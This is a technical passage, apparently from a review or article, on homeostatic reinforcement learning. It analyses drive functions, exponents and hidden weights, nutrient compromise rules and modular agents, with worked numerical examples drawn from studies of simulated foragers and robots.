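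The larger difference is that the Ant's reward specifies the desired behaviour, which is to move in one fixed direction as fast as possible. An Ant that stands still also collects about 1,000 points in a full episode of 1,000 steps if it keeps its torso at a healthy height and applies no torque. Walking therefore increases its total only if the reward for forward speed exceeds the penalty for effort. The two-nutrient animal will go wherever the food is, whereas a designer has to change the Ant's reward to make it walk the other way.

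The Ant also has no reason to behave differently late in an episode than early on. Yoshida and colleagues found in 2024 that the trained agents in both benchmark environments changed their behaviour according to their internal state. A task reward designed to produce such flexibility may not do so. Qian and colleagues penalised hot motors and found that their robot tended to walk in a conservative posture even when its motors were cool, which hindered it on slopes and stairs.

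A walking reward can have far fewer terms than the Ant's, so the Ant's reward is not the toughest comparison for a homeostatic one. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a physical version of the Ant at a third of the scale and rewarded it only for the distance it had moved in a given direction since the last step. When the robot leaves a circle on the floor, the direction reverses and it has to walk back. It learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with each of two quite different algorithms, without a drive function, a survival bonus, or penalties for effort and contact.

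A homeostatic reward is not always the most direct way to get a robot walking. If the designer only wants the robot to walk back and forth, the progress reward is clearly the better choice. But that reward depends on an overhead camera, which tracks markers on the robot's body to measure how far it has moved. Yoshida and colleagues stress that their agents' rewards use only information local to the agent. A robot that kept learning outside the laboratory could still read its own battery level, but it would no longer have the camera.

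### The penalties and the factor of 100

Yoshida and colleagues write that they added the posture and torque penalties "to facilitate the training". The penalties apply at every step, while meals are rare, so the small multipliers (0.005 and 0.0005, against a factor of 100) are not enough to show that the penalties are negligible.

Drive-reduction reward in effect penalizes the agent at every step by 1 − γ times its drive, and here that penalty is multiplied by 100. With γ at 0.99, the hunger penalty per step equals the drive, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. If torque commands run from −1 to 1, as they do for the Ant, full torque at all eight joints adds a penalty of 8 × 0.0005 = 0.004 per step. Having one nutrient about 0.06 away from its setpoint gives the same penalty, and that deviation is smaller than the amount of nutrient in one ball.

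| Discount factor | Multiplier on the fall in drive | Deviation in one nutrient that costs as much as full torque |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.06 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.63 |

With the first setting, the penalties should matter mainly when the animal is nearly satisfied. With the last, an animal could be well on its way to starvation before its hunger outweighed the penalty for a hard run to food. The factor of 100 multiplies only the homeostatic part of the reward, so it sets the weight of hunger relative to comfort, and its effect depends on the discount factor.

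The posture penalty is larger in practice. An animal lying on its back has a roll error of 180 degrees, or about 3.14 radians, so the penalty is 0.005 × 3.14² ≈ 0.05 per step. With the first setting in the table, this equals the penalty for a nutrient deviation of 0.22, or about two balls' worth. An upside-down animal therefore has a clear reason to turn over even when it is well fed and the position does its body no harm.

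### What would any learner have needed?

Homeostatic reward should not be blamed for every choice in the simulation, because some would be needed with any reward. Any learner needs a body, a way to move it and a rule for when to start again, and a foraging agent also needs food and a way to detect it. The choices worth identifying are those a designer made because the reward alone was not enough.

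The posture penalty is the clearest case of task engineering, because it penalizes the animal for not holding itself as a walking animal should. The homeostatic reward already gives the animal a reason to stay upright, since an animal on its back will presumably go hungry, but without the penalty it might take much longer to learn this. The Open Ant learned without such a penalty, though its agent chose joint positions and left the torques to the motors, which makes walking easier to learn. The most direct test of how much the penalties help would be to run the two-nutrient animal with both set to zero.

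The torque penalty is easier to justify. In this body, nutrients fall at the same rate whether the agent runs or lies still, whereas a real animal burns more energy when it moves. The penalty stands in for this missing part of metabolism, which a designer could instead build into the body dynamics. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* also adds a penalty for motion to the homeostatic error. Such a penalty counts as reward engineering if it reflects how the designer would like the body to move rather than what movement does to the body.

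The fatal limits have little influence on what the agent does. Starvation is more than 6,000 steps away for an agent at its setpoints, and a discount factor of 0.99 gives anything that distant practically no weight. The agent eats because of its present drive. The limits do matter for training, since they determine how long an unsuccessful agent keeps trying before it starts again. Yoshida and colleagues also start each episode with both nutrients within one sixth of a unit of the setpoint, so even the hungriest new agent has more than four and a half minutes to find a ball by chance.

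The placement of the food serves the same purpose. Before the agent can walk, it learns only from accidental meals, so it needs food close enough to reach by accident. The problem would be the same in principle in a field with only two balls of food, but the agent might never get its first reward. The designer doesn't directly reward first steps, but has to choose a world in which they tend to lead to food.

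The food sensors are the largest built-in help. The agent receives 69 numbers at each step, of which 27 describe the position and movement of its body and 2 give its nutrient levels. The other 40 are food readings, which show how near the closest red ball and the closest blue ball are in each of 20 directions, up to a distance of 5 metres. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn what food looks like or how to tell the colours apart.

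An agent rewarded for capturing food would need the same sensors, so they are not a flaw in the homeostatic formula, but they do weaken the claim that foraging emerged from internal needs alone. In a 2024 extension of the work, Yoshida and colleagues partly addressed this objection by training an agent whose inputs included images. They found that what stood out to it visually depended on the environment where it had to survive.

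The designer can also choose the structure of the policy. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, added an attention mechanism to the policy network to help it learn behaviour that suits the body's current state. The reward is as short as before, but the designer has done extra work to make it effective.

### From simulated nutrients to a real robot

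Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi applied the approach to a physical robot in a 2024 preprint, *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*. The robot sensed physical information from inside its own body instead of invented nutrients. In the grant report, Yoshida calls this the first time anyone had produced behaviour from homeostasis in a real robot. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues cites the study as evidence that homeostatic reward is robust enough to work in real-world systems.

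Moving to hardware strengthens the case for outsourcing. Yoshida and colleagues describe the simulated animal's two nutrients as entirely hypothetical, and they had to specify how fast the nutrient levels fall, how much a ball restores and at what level the animal dies. A physical robot's battery drains and its motors heat up without anyone writing equations for them. Lupu and colleagues list overheating among the physical effects that are difficult to model.

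The designer still has to choose the needs, setpoints and weights, and ordinary engineering decisions can remove a need. Lupu and colleagues power the Open Ant from a wall socket so that it can learn without interruption, so it has no battery charge to maintain. Motor temperature could still serve as a need, since the platform lets users add it to the agent's observations.

Learning is also slower on a real body, and mistakes are more expensive. A simulated animal that starves can restart at once, but a robot with a burnt-out motor needs repair. At 20 steps a second, the 150 million steps allowed for the two-nutrient animal would take a single robot 87 days of continuous running. Designers can avoid this by training in simulation first, but then they have to write the body dynamics after all.

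## A simulated forager with two nutrients: how curvature and weights set priorities

An agent such as the two-nutrient animal often cannot meet all its needs at once. Which need it meets first depends on its drive function.

Suppose an agent is 4 units short of energy and 2 units short of warmth, and its next action can reduce either deficit by 1. The drive function in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* is

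drive = (energy deviation^n + warmth deviation^n)^(1/m)

The designer chooses the exponents n and m. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive starts at 16 + 4 = 20. Eating lowers it to 9 + 4 = 13, for a reward of 7. Warming up lowers it to 16 + 1 = 17, for a reward of 3. The table repeats the calculation for other exponents.

| n | m | Drive at the start | Reward for eating | Reward for warming up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
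| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 16.5 | 6.6 | 0.46 |

With both exponents at 1, the agent has no preference between eating and warming up, although its energy deficit is twice its warmth deficit. In every other row it eats first, and in the last row eating gives about 14 times as much reward as warming up.

Euclidean, or straight-line, distance requires m = n = 2, as Yoshida and colleagues state in their 2025 review. The 2014 paper mistakenly uses the term for m = n = 1, which adds up the deviations. The review swaps the two letters, so its m is the 2014 paper's n. Here n is always the exponent on each deviation.

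### Units as hidden weights

As with the Fahrenheit thermometer, changing a unit can reverse the agent's choice, just as changing a weight can. The next table starts from the squared drive, with n = 2 and m = 1.

| Change to the drive function | Reward for eating | Reward for warming up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 |
| Warmth has a weight of 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Warmth is measured in units half the size | 7 | 12 |

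In the last row, the units are half as large, so a deficit of 2 units becomes a deficit of 4, and the same amount of warming as before removes 2 of them. The warmth term falls from 16 to 4, so the reward is 12.

Making a unit c times smaller multiplies that variable's term by c^n. Halving the unit has the same effect as a weight of 2 when n is 1, 4 when n is 2, and 16 when n is 4. A designer who balances two needs and later raises the exponent may change that balance.

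The two-nutrient animal has a hidden weighting of this kind. It dies when either nutrient is more than 1 unit from its setpoint, so its designers in effect measure each deviation as a fraction of the fatal one. Robot builders could do the same by dividing the charge deviation by the distance to an empty battery, and the temperature deviation by the distance to motor failure. This is a sensible starting point, but it treats halfway to a flat battery as being as bad as halfway to a ruined motor, even though a ruined motor is harder to repair. It also works only for variables with a point of failure. The internal variables that Candia-Rivera lists for artificial agents include the agent's uncertainty, which has no obvious point of failure.

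### What the two exponents do

Keramati and Gutkin chose their drive function to reproduce several facts about animals. A hungrier animal works harder for food, a strong need makes an animal less interested in satisfying other needs, and animals tend to avoid risk. They give one condition for all of these, n > m > 1. Examining its parts separately shows which exponent produces which behaviour.

Let S be the sum of all the deviations after each has been raised to the power n, so that the drive is S^(1/m). If x is the deviation of one variable, a small reduction in x earns, per unit,

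(n/m) × x^(n−1) × S^(1/m − 1)

The other needs affect this reward only through S, which grows when any of them grows. If m is greater than 1, the exponent on S is negative, so the reward shrinks as the other needs grow. If m is 1, the last factor is always 1 and the needs do not affect each other's rewards.

Urgency, meaning that the same portion of food is worth more to a hungrier agent, depends on both exponents. A larger x raises x^(n−1) if n > 1, but it also raises S, which lowers the reward if m > 1. When x is the only deviation, the drive is x^(n/m), which gets steeper as x grows only if n > m. Other needs weaken the effect of x on S, so if m ≥ 1, n > m guarantees urgency whatever else the agent needs.

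Risk aversion follows from the same condition. If the drive gets steeper as the deviation grows, each unit of food brings less reward than the one before. Suppose an agent is 4 units short and can have either 1 unit for certain or a coin toss between 2 units and nothing. If the drive is the square of the deviation, the certain unit gives a reward of 7. The coin toss gives 12 or nothing, which averages 6, so the agent takes the certain unit. With both exponents at 1, the two options are worth the same.

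| n | m | Urgency and risk aversion | Suppression by other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 2 | 2 | only while another need is unmet | yes |
| 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| 4 | 2 | yes | yes |

The two-nutrient animal has the exponents in the third row. However short it is of red, the reward for eating blue stays the same.

Suppression does not change which need the agent addresses in a single step. Taking a root keeps numbers in the same order, so the action that lowers S most gives the largest reward for every value of m. The exponent m matters when the agent weighs its needs against something outside the drive, such as effort. Suppose warming up by 1 unit carries an effort penalty of 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the reward for warming up is only 0.46 while the agent is 4 units short of energy, so the agent doesn't do it. Once the energy deficit has fallen to 1, the reward is 2.7, and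 the agent warms up. With squared drive, the reward is 3 in both cases.

Keramati and Gutkin cite animals that behave like the suppressed agent. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The same property could be dangerous in a robot. A robot with a nearly empty battery would get less reward for cooling its motors, so it might not cool them if doing so took effort or delayed a task.

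They also report a simulation of risk aversion, in which an agent learned to prefer a compartment with a predictable energy supply over one that supplied the same energy on average but less predictably. But this agent started at its setpoint and stayed close to it, where even the plain sum of deviations discourages gambling. An even chance of gaining or losing 1 unit raises the drive from 0 to 1 either way. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for any particular exponents.

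Experiments on real animals have not supplied the exponents either. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, fitted a homeostatic model to rats that lacked sodium and could choose between salt solutions. They inferred the setpoint, the learning rate and four other quantities from the rats' preferences, but not the two exponents. Their model has only one internal variable, so the drive depends only on the ratio of n to m, and no experiment of this kind could reveal whether m is greater than 1. Duriez and colleagues describe measuring the drive function from behaviour as a key challenge and leave open how the brain ranks several drives.

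### Three compromises on an unbalanced diet

Biologists can observe how animals rank two nutrients without knowing their drive functions. They first let an animal choose freely between foods and record how much of each nutrient it eats, which is its intake target. They then give other animals a single food with a fixed ratio of nutrients. Morimoto (2023) explains in *Nutrigonometry IV* that such an animal controls how much it eats but not the ratio, so its intake can only move along a straight line, called a nutritional rail. If the rail misses the target, the animal must eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or both. Its "rule of compromise" determines where on the rail it stops.

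For example, suppose the target is 10 units each of red and blue nutrient, but the only food has twice as much red as blue. Each of three rules of compromise leads the forager to eat a different amount.

| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten | Red surplus | Blue deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Equal distance | 13.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| No interaction, with only blue regulated | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

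Under the closest-distance rule, the animal stops at the point on the rail nearest to the target in a straight line. The line from that point to the target meets the rail at a right angle, and Morimoto uses this angle to test whether real animals follow the rule. Under the equal-distance rule, the animal stops when its surplus of one nutrient equals its deficit of the other. Under the no-interaction rule, it eats until it has enough of one nutrient and ignores the other.

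An agent whose drive is the sum of two squared deviations should follow the closest-distance rule. Each bite moves its body along the rail and is rewarding as long as it brings the body nearer to the setpoint. Changing the exponent, n, moves the stopping point. With n = 1, the agent in the example stops at 10 red and 5 blue, because another bite would increase the surplus of one nutrient by more than it reduced the deficit of the other. With n = 4, it stops at about 12.8 red and 6.4 blue. As n gets very large, only the larger deviation matters, so curvature alone makes the agent follow the equal-distance rule and eat until the two deviations are equal.

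A drive function can also ignore surpluses. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) includes a one-sided drive like this, with a fixed weight for each variable, on the grounds that a sated agent would not deliberately make itself hungry again. With this drive, the agent in the example would eat 20 red and 10 blue, because extra red no longer counts against eating more. Such a drive would suit a body that can store or excrete what it doesn't need, but it could kill the two-nutrient animal, which dies of surpluses as well as deficits.

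Real animals don't all follow the same rule. In Morimoto's analysis of earlier experiments, the migratory locust, which eats only grasses, roughly followed the closest-distance rule. The desert locust, which eats many kinds of plants, tolerated larger surpluses. Fruit flies followed the rule on some foods, but ate less of the foods richest in carbohydrate than the rule predicts.

The desert locust is a useful case because the same insect can change between a solitary, inactive form and a mobile, swarming one. Simpson and colleagues (2002), in *A comparison of nutritional regulation in solitarious- and gregarious-phase nymphs of the desert locust*, offered both forms a choice of foods and found no difference in their intake targets for protein and carbohydrate. When each insect had only one unbalanced food, however, the swarming form ate more of it. On the food with the most carbohydrate and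 least protein, the swarming insects became fatter and more of them died, while none of the solitary insects died on any diet. The two forms share a target but set different priorities when they cannot reach it, so the setpoint alone is not enough to predict behaviour.

Simpson and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the insects are likely to eat next. A swarming locust travels far and has a good chance of finding a food with the opposite imbalance, which would make its present surplus part of a balanced diet. A solitary locust stays among a few kinds of plants, so a surplus is more likely to harm it without any later benefit.

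### One reward, three metabolisms

Yoshida and colleagues tried to reproduce all three rules in the two-nutrient animal. They changed only the metabolism, keeping the reward function and training settings the same, including the small posture and torque penalties. For each rule, they trained a separate agent to walk and forage.

For closest distance, they kept the simplest metabolism, in which each colour of food replenishes only its own nutrient.

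In the no-interaction condition, the red nutrient level stays constant, and the body immediately discards any red food. A constant level cannot produce a reward, so the agent only has a reason to regulate blue.

For equal distance, Yoshida and colleagues let a surplus of one nutrient make up for a deficit of the other. After each step, if one nutrient is above its setpoint and the other below, the body converts as much of the surplus as it can. With red at +0.3 and blue at −0.2, for instance, it converts 0.2 units, leaving red at +0.1 and blue at 0. The conversion does not change the total, so the agent does best to eat until the total reaches its target. At that point, the surplus it has eaten of one nutrient equals the shortfall in the other. They describe the conversion as a simplified version of how real bodies make glucose from other nutrients.

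The test copied the animal experiments. Yoshida and colleagues stopped all learning and put each trained agent back into the same field, but gave all twenty balls the same mixture of nutrients. The red share ranged from 20 to 80 per cent across the test conditions. The agents foraged for 8,000 steps, or 6 minutes and 40 seconds, in 20 sessions for each mixture. Each of the three metabolisms produced the expected curve.

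Agents with the simplest metabolism picked the colour they were short of, while those with the converting metabolism ate both colours, and only when short of both nutrients. This follows almost directly from the conversion, which never leaves the body with a surplus of one nutrient and a deficit of the other.

The closest-distance rule fit worst for the agents with the simplest metabolism on foods rich in red, where they took in more red than it predicts. Yoshida and colleagues suspect that habits from training caused this. An agent that was short of blue had learned to look for blue balls, and it kept eating them in the test even though they now contained mostly red nutrient. A robot with the same habit could keep returning to a charger that no longer works.

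Two of these metabolisms were designed to express the no-interaction and equal-distance rules, as described in a two-page forerunner of the study, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains foraging strategies* (Arikawa, Yoshida and colleagues, 2023). The experiments therefore do not show that real locusts follow these rules because of their metabolism, but they do show that changing the body dynamics can alter an agent's priorities as thoroughly as changing its reward, even when the agent has to learn everything from scratch.

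The metabolic account also leaves out the food an animal can expect to find, which is the basis of the explanation Simpson and colleagues favour for the desert locust. Arikawa and colleagues mention that real animals may switch rules when conditions change, but leave this for future work. A fairer test would give all the agents the same metabolism and train some where foods with opposite imbalances are common and others where they are rare. If the two groups learned different compromises, the designer would have one less thing to specify.

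### Changing the rule with weights

In another experiment, Yoshida and colleagues returned to the simplest metabolism and changed the weights instead. The idea came from *A geometry of regulatory scaling*, in which Cheng, Simpson and Raubenheimer (2008) looked for a common geometrical description of how insects, birds and mammals, including humans, compromise when feeding. As an animal gives one nutrient more and more weight, the closest-distance rule gradually turns into the no-interaction rule.

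The researchers trained agents with blue-to-red weights of 1:1, 2:1, 4:1, 8:1 and 16:1. They scaled each pair of weights so that the two multipliers in the drive function add up to 2, which keeps the homeostatic reward from becoming much larger than the other penalties as the weight on blue rises. The last two columns of the table apply these drive functions to the earlier example, with a target of 10 for each nutrient and a food with twice as much red as blue.

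| Blue : red weight | Multiplier on blue² | Multiplier on red² | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2:1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 4:1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 8:1 | 1.78 | 0.22 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 16:1 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 18 | 9 |

The trained agents' behaviour matched this calculation. In the normal field, Yoshida and colleagues averaged the squared deviations over 10,000 steps in 100 runs for each setting, and found that red strayed further from its setpoint, relative to blue, as the weight on blue rose. In the single-food tests, run 20 times per condition, the agents with equal weights stayed near the closest-distance curve, and heavier weights on blue moved them towards the no-interaction curve. Because the drive is squared, a designer could accidentally produce the 16:1 agent by recording the blue nutrient in units a quarter of the size.

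Some agents died during these tests. The averages include only runs in which the agent lived for the full 8,000 steps, and Yoshida and colleagues left out conditions in which too few of the 20 runs lasted that long. The drive function may account for some of the deaths. During a test, the body uses 1.2 units of each nutrient. On the reddest food, each ball supplies 0.08 red and 0.02 blue. An agent with equal weights that starts at its setpoints minimises its drive by eating about 18 balls, which leaves it with a red surplus of 0.2 and a blue deficit of 0.85. At 16:1, drive is lowest after about 37 balls, which would leave a red surplus of 1.8. The agent dies when the surplus passes 1, so the intake that minimises drive is fatal at 16:1, and even at 8:1.

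The two ways of producing the no-interaction pattern differ in their effect on survival. Ignoring red is harmless when the metabolism discards it. But if the agent ignores red because its weight is small, the surplus builds up in its body and can kill it. A low weight is therefore safe only for a variable that the agent can neglect without harm. Yoshida and colleagues describe no interaction as the limit of an ever larger weight on blue, which is right for what the agent eats but not for its chances of survival.

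### Designing the compromise in advance

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the long-term behaviour of homeostatic agents "can be predicted and designed" from the body's internal dynamics and the weights on its drives. They have in mind household robots that must fit charging, cooling and replacing worn parts around their housework. They also suggest using the method for ecological simulations with many animals, where designing each by hand would be impractical.

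The results support this for conditions close to those in training. The geometry predicts the agents' diet without any information about joints or torques, even though the agents had to learn to use both. A designer can therefore work out a weight before training starts. On the example food, a designer who would accept a red surplus of at most 5 units can read off a weight of 4:1. This takes much less work than training one agent after another until the behaviour looks right. The prediction assumes that the agent has learned the best policy for the environment it is in, which the agents that kept eating blue balls had not.

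Inferring the cause from an agent's behaviour is harder, as it was with the overeating agents. If an agent eats too much red, the cause may be a small weight on red, a small unit for blue, a high exponent, or a metabolism that converts or discards the surplus. Someone who checks only the reward function can miss the cause, because agents in the first set of experiments had different priorities despite having the same reward.

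Someone also still has to judge that a surplus of 5 units is acceptable. Any formula that adds all the needs together requires an exchange rate between them, but a designer could instead try giving each need its own learner.

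## One learner for each need: can the weights be avoided?

An agent with a separate learner for each need doesn't have to resolve conflicts between needs until it acts. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared this design with an ordinary agent that learns from one combined reward, partly because combining rewards may be undesirable when the relative importance of the needs is unknown or changes. Their modular agent learned better in several ways, but it still weights the needs, because adding up the learners' values amounts to giving each a weight of 1.

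### Four resources at four corners

The agents live in a grid world with four resources, each of which replenishes one internal variable. The resources are most plentiful at the four corners of a square 10 steps wide, decrease with distance following a bell curve, and never run out. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and each variable rises by the amount of its resource in the new cell and falls by 0.004. All four variables start at 0.5 and have a setpoint of 5.

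At its peak, a resource adds about 0.16 per step, enough to bring its variable up to the setpoint in about 30 steps. Three steps from the peak, it no longer makes up for the decay. The agent sees only the three-by-three patch of cells around itself, and it starts in the middle of the square, where there is almost none of any resource. It has to discover the corners and then keep travelling between them, because the other three variables fall while it replenishes one. Training is a single run of 30,000 steps with no restarts.

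### One network or four

Both agents learn Q-values, which here assume that the agent will take the best actions after the current one. After each step, the learner moves its estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discount factor times the highest Q-value in the new state. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, so if a move earns 2 and the best Q-value in the next cell is 6, the estimate moves towards 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. Because the internal variables can take any value, the estimates are computed by a neural network, called a deep Q-network, rather than stored in a table.

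The single agent has one such network and earns drive-reduction reward with the exponents n = 4 and m = 2. If d₁ to d₄ are the four deviations, its drive is

drive = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

The modular agent has four smaller networks, called modules. Each receives the same inputs as the single agent, but its reward depends on only one variable. With a single term under the root, a module's drive is √(d⁴) = d². The agent adds the four modules' Q-values for each direction and moves in the direction with the highest total.

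Both agents have about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues tuned settings such as the discount factor for the single agent and reused them for the modular one, which should have favoured the single agent.

### Exploration, speed and disturbance

A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. The usual remedy is to have it act at random with some probability that falls during training. Dulberg and colleagues lowered this probability from 1 to 0.01 over periods ranging from 1 step to 10,000. The single agent did better with longer declines, but the length made little difference to the modular agent's performance. With a one-step decline, and so almost no random exploration, the modular agent did as well as the best single agents or better.

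Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the modules replaces random exploration. While the agent travels to a corner to relieve one need, the other three modules also learn from what it passes on the way. This is plausible when the four resources are in different corners. If they were all in the same cell, the modules would seldom disagree, and the benefit would probably shrink.

The modular agents also reached stable levels sooner, while the single agents overshot their setpoints at first. Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one variable at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. Over 50 runs, the modular agents kept the other three variables stable, but the single agents controlled them less well after the change and did not clearly recover.

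The drive function may explain much of this last result. A variable fixed at 20 is 15 units from its setpoint, which adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the single agent's square root, so the other needs hardly affect the drive. The table gives the reward for completely removing a deficit in one of those other needs while the remaining two are at their setpoints.

| Deficit removed | Single agent, before the disturbance | Single agent, after | Modular agent, before and after |
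|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.57 | 16 |

This is the suppression that an m above 1 produces. A single agent with squared drive would have kept its full reward, but Dulberg and colleagues don't report testing one, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of having four learners from that of changing the drive function.

The same problem affects the other comparisons, though less severely. With the single agent's exponents, eating was about 14 times as rewarding as warming up in the earlier example. With the modular agent's, the ratio would be only 7 to 3. Dulberg and colleagues scored both agents by the unweighted sum of their deviations, which counts a unit of either need equally, so the modular agent's reward was closer to the scoring measure than the single agent's was.

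Their later journal paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to various environments. Modular agents again explored without imposed randomness and coped with changes in their surroundings. They also maintained homeostasis well as the number of needs increased, which the paper attributes partly to more efficient representation. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues also interpret the results as suggesting that modular agents are more efficient in complex environments.

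The modules' efficiency could come from having fewer combinations of need levels to learn about. If a learner distinguishes ten levels of each need, four needs have 10,000 combinations and eight have 100 million. A module that tracks only its own need has ten levels to learn about, so eight modules have 80 in total. This reduction depends on the needs being independent, as they are in the 2022 grid world. If the body converts one nutrient into another, as in one version of the two-nutrient animal, each module would have to track both.

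### Adding values is a choice of weights

Suppose a robot has one module for energy and one for temperature. It can use a fast charger in the sun, rest in the shade, or use a slow charger in the shade. The modules have learned these Q-values:

| Action | Energy module | Temperature module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charger in the sun | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Rest in the shade | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Slow charger in the shade | 9 | 5 | 14 |

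A robot that adds the modules' Q-values uses the slow charger. If its thermometer reads in Fahrenheit instead, then with squared drive the temperature module's rewards and Q-values are all multiplied by 3.24. The totals become 13.2 for the fast charger, 26.4 for the shade and 25.2 for the slow charger, so the robot rests in the shade. With the original thermometer and a weight of 5 on energy, the totals would be 51, 41 and 50, and the robot would use the fast charger.

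The number of modules also acts as a weight. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes a modular model that adds up a separate Q-value for every object of a given kind, such as each nearby obstacle. If the robot's designer gave each of three motors its own temperature module, with the same values as above, the totals would be 13, 25 and 24. The robot would then rest in the shade, as if the designer had given a single temperature module a weight of 3.

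In that model, each module also has its own discount factor, which can act as another hidden weight. If relief worth 16 arrives on the tenth step, its present value is 6.2 with a discount factor of 0.9 and only 0.03 with a factor of 0.5. A designer who gives two modules different discount factors is therefore also deciding which need the robot can be motivated to cross a room to meet.

### Other ways to settle a conflict

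Addition is only one possible rule. Humphrys, in *An abstract decentralised model of mind*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, considers rules that give a single module full control at each step. He wanted to spare designers from setting the strength of each drive by hand. A Q-learner already estimates how much each action matters to its own reward, so he proposed using these estimates to decide which module gets control.

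The next table applies four of his rules to the robot's original Q-values. Under each rule, the module with the higher score decides.

| What the rule compares | Energy score | Temperature score | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Q-value | 10 | 6 | Fast charger |
| Gap between best and worst Q-value | 3 | 5 | Rest in the shade |
| Best Q-value, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.07 | 0.93 | Fast charger |
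| Loss if the other module decides | 3 | 5 | Rest in the shade |

The slow charger is nearly the best option for both modules, but none of these rules ever selects it because neither module rates it highest. With addition included, the same learned values lead to three different actions depending on the rule, so whoever picks the rule sets the robot's priorities.

The rule based on loss is the most sophisticated of the four, because each module can learn its loss from experience. A module doesn't compete for control when another module's action already serves its need. But each module's loss is measured in units of its own reward, so doubling the energy module's rewards would raise its loss from 3 to 6, and the robot would go to the fast charger. Humphrys also points out that the winner can depend on which module was in control at the start.

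Standard deviations solve the problem of units without requiring the designer to choose a scale. Doubling all of a module's Q-values also doubles their standard deviation, so the score stays the same. But the score contains too little information about urgency. Humphrys gives the case of a module with only two actions. Unless they are equally good, the better one is always exactly one standard deviation above the mean, however large the gap between them. A robot that is slightly low on charge and about to burn out a motor could therefore give both needs the same score.

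Dulberg and colleagues propose a more complex arbitrator for future work, such as another reinforcement learning agent that adjusts the weights as conditions change. That agent would need its own reward, so somebody would have to define what counts as a good balance between the needs. Humphrys describes an earlier method with this structure, in which a switch learns from a global reward which module should act. The designer must then once again write one reward for the whole robot.

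### When equal weights still go wrong

Even if the designer wants equal weights, adding Q-values can lead to bad decisions. As Humphrys observes, each module works as if it alone controlled the body. It calculates its Q-values as if all later actions will be the best ones for its own need, although the other modules will influence those actions too.

A robot is at a junction where three paths meet. Each path has a supply two steps along it, which earns a different module a single reward of 1. The robot can start down a path or wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting down a path has a value of 0.9 for the module whose supply is there. For each of the other two modules, the value is 0.9³ = 0.73, calculated as if the robot will turn back at once and fetch that module's supply. The total is 2.36. Waiting delays each supply by only one step, so it has a value of 0.81 for every module and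 a total of 2.43. The robot therefore waits, and since the totals are the same at every later step, it waits forever and relieves none of its needs.

A single learner rewarded for all three supplies would collect them. With a discount factor of 0.5, as in the 2022 study, moving and waiting both have a value of 0.75. Dulberg and colleagues' agents also could not choose to wait, so their good results don't rule out this failure in a robot that can stand still and plans further ahead.

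### Changing one need at a time

Separate learners do reduce the designer's work in other ways. In the grid world, the modular agent needed no carefully tuned exploration schedule. Needs are also easier to add or adjust. Adding a need to a combined drive changes the single agent's reward, so its existing Q-values become outdated. In a modular agent, the old modules can keep their rewards while the designer trains a new one, though the designer still has to choose a suitable scale for the new module's values before adding them to the sum. Changing one setpoint likewise changes only one module's reward.

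Separate learners also make the weights easier to adjust. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues propose that a brain circuit in the basal ganglia learns the value of each type of reward separately, then combines these values according to the body's state. *Reward Bases* compares this with a closely related model that multiplies each reward by the priority of its drive before learning from it. In that model, the stored values reflect old priorities until the animal has relearned them. If the animal applies the priority only when it makes a choice, a new priority takes effect at once. A change in hunger can then also affect the value of food alone, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's shortcut for habits makes a hungrier rat work harder for water as well.

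A robot designer could use the same trick. Multiplying a module's Q-values by 2 after training gives the values it would have learned from twice the reward. The designer can therefore try several sets of weights on one trained agent, whereas Yoshida and colleagues had to train separate agents for their five weight ratios.

It is still largely unknown how much either of Dulberg and colleagues' agents depends on its drive function. They tested the single agent with a range of setpoints, ten runs for each, and it reached them all, though it ended slightly low. They suggest that it undershot because its variables started so far below their targets. They report no such test for the modular agent, and no test of other exponents for either agent. All four needs also had the same setpoint, starting level and rate of decay, so equal weights were the obvious choice. A more demanding test would include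 one need that is fatal after a small deviation and another that the agent can safely neglect. An unweighted sum could then lead the agent to put the harmless need ahead of the fatal one.

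## The Hungry-Thirsty grid world: rewards over two needs, chosen by search and by experts

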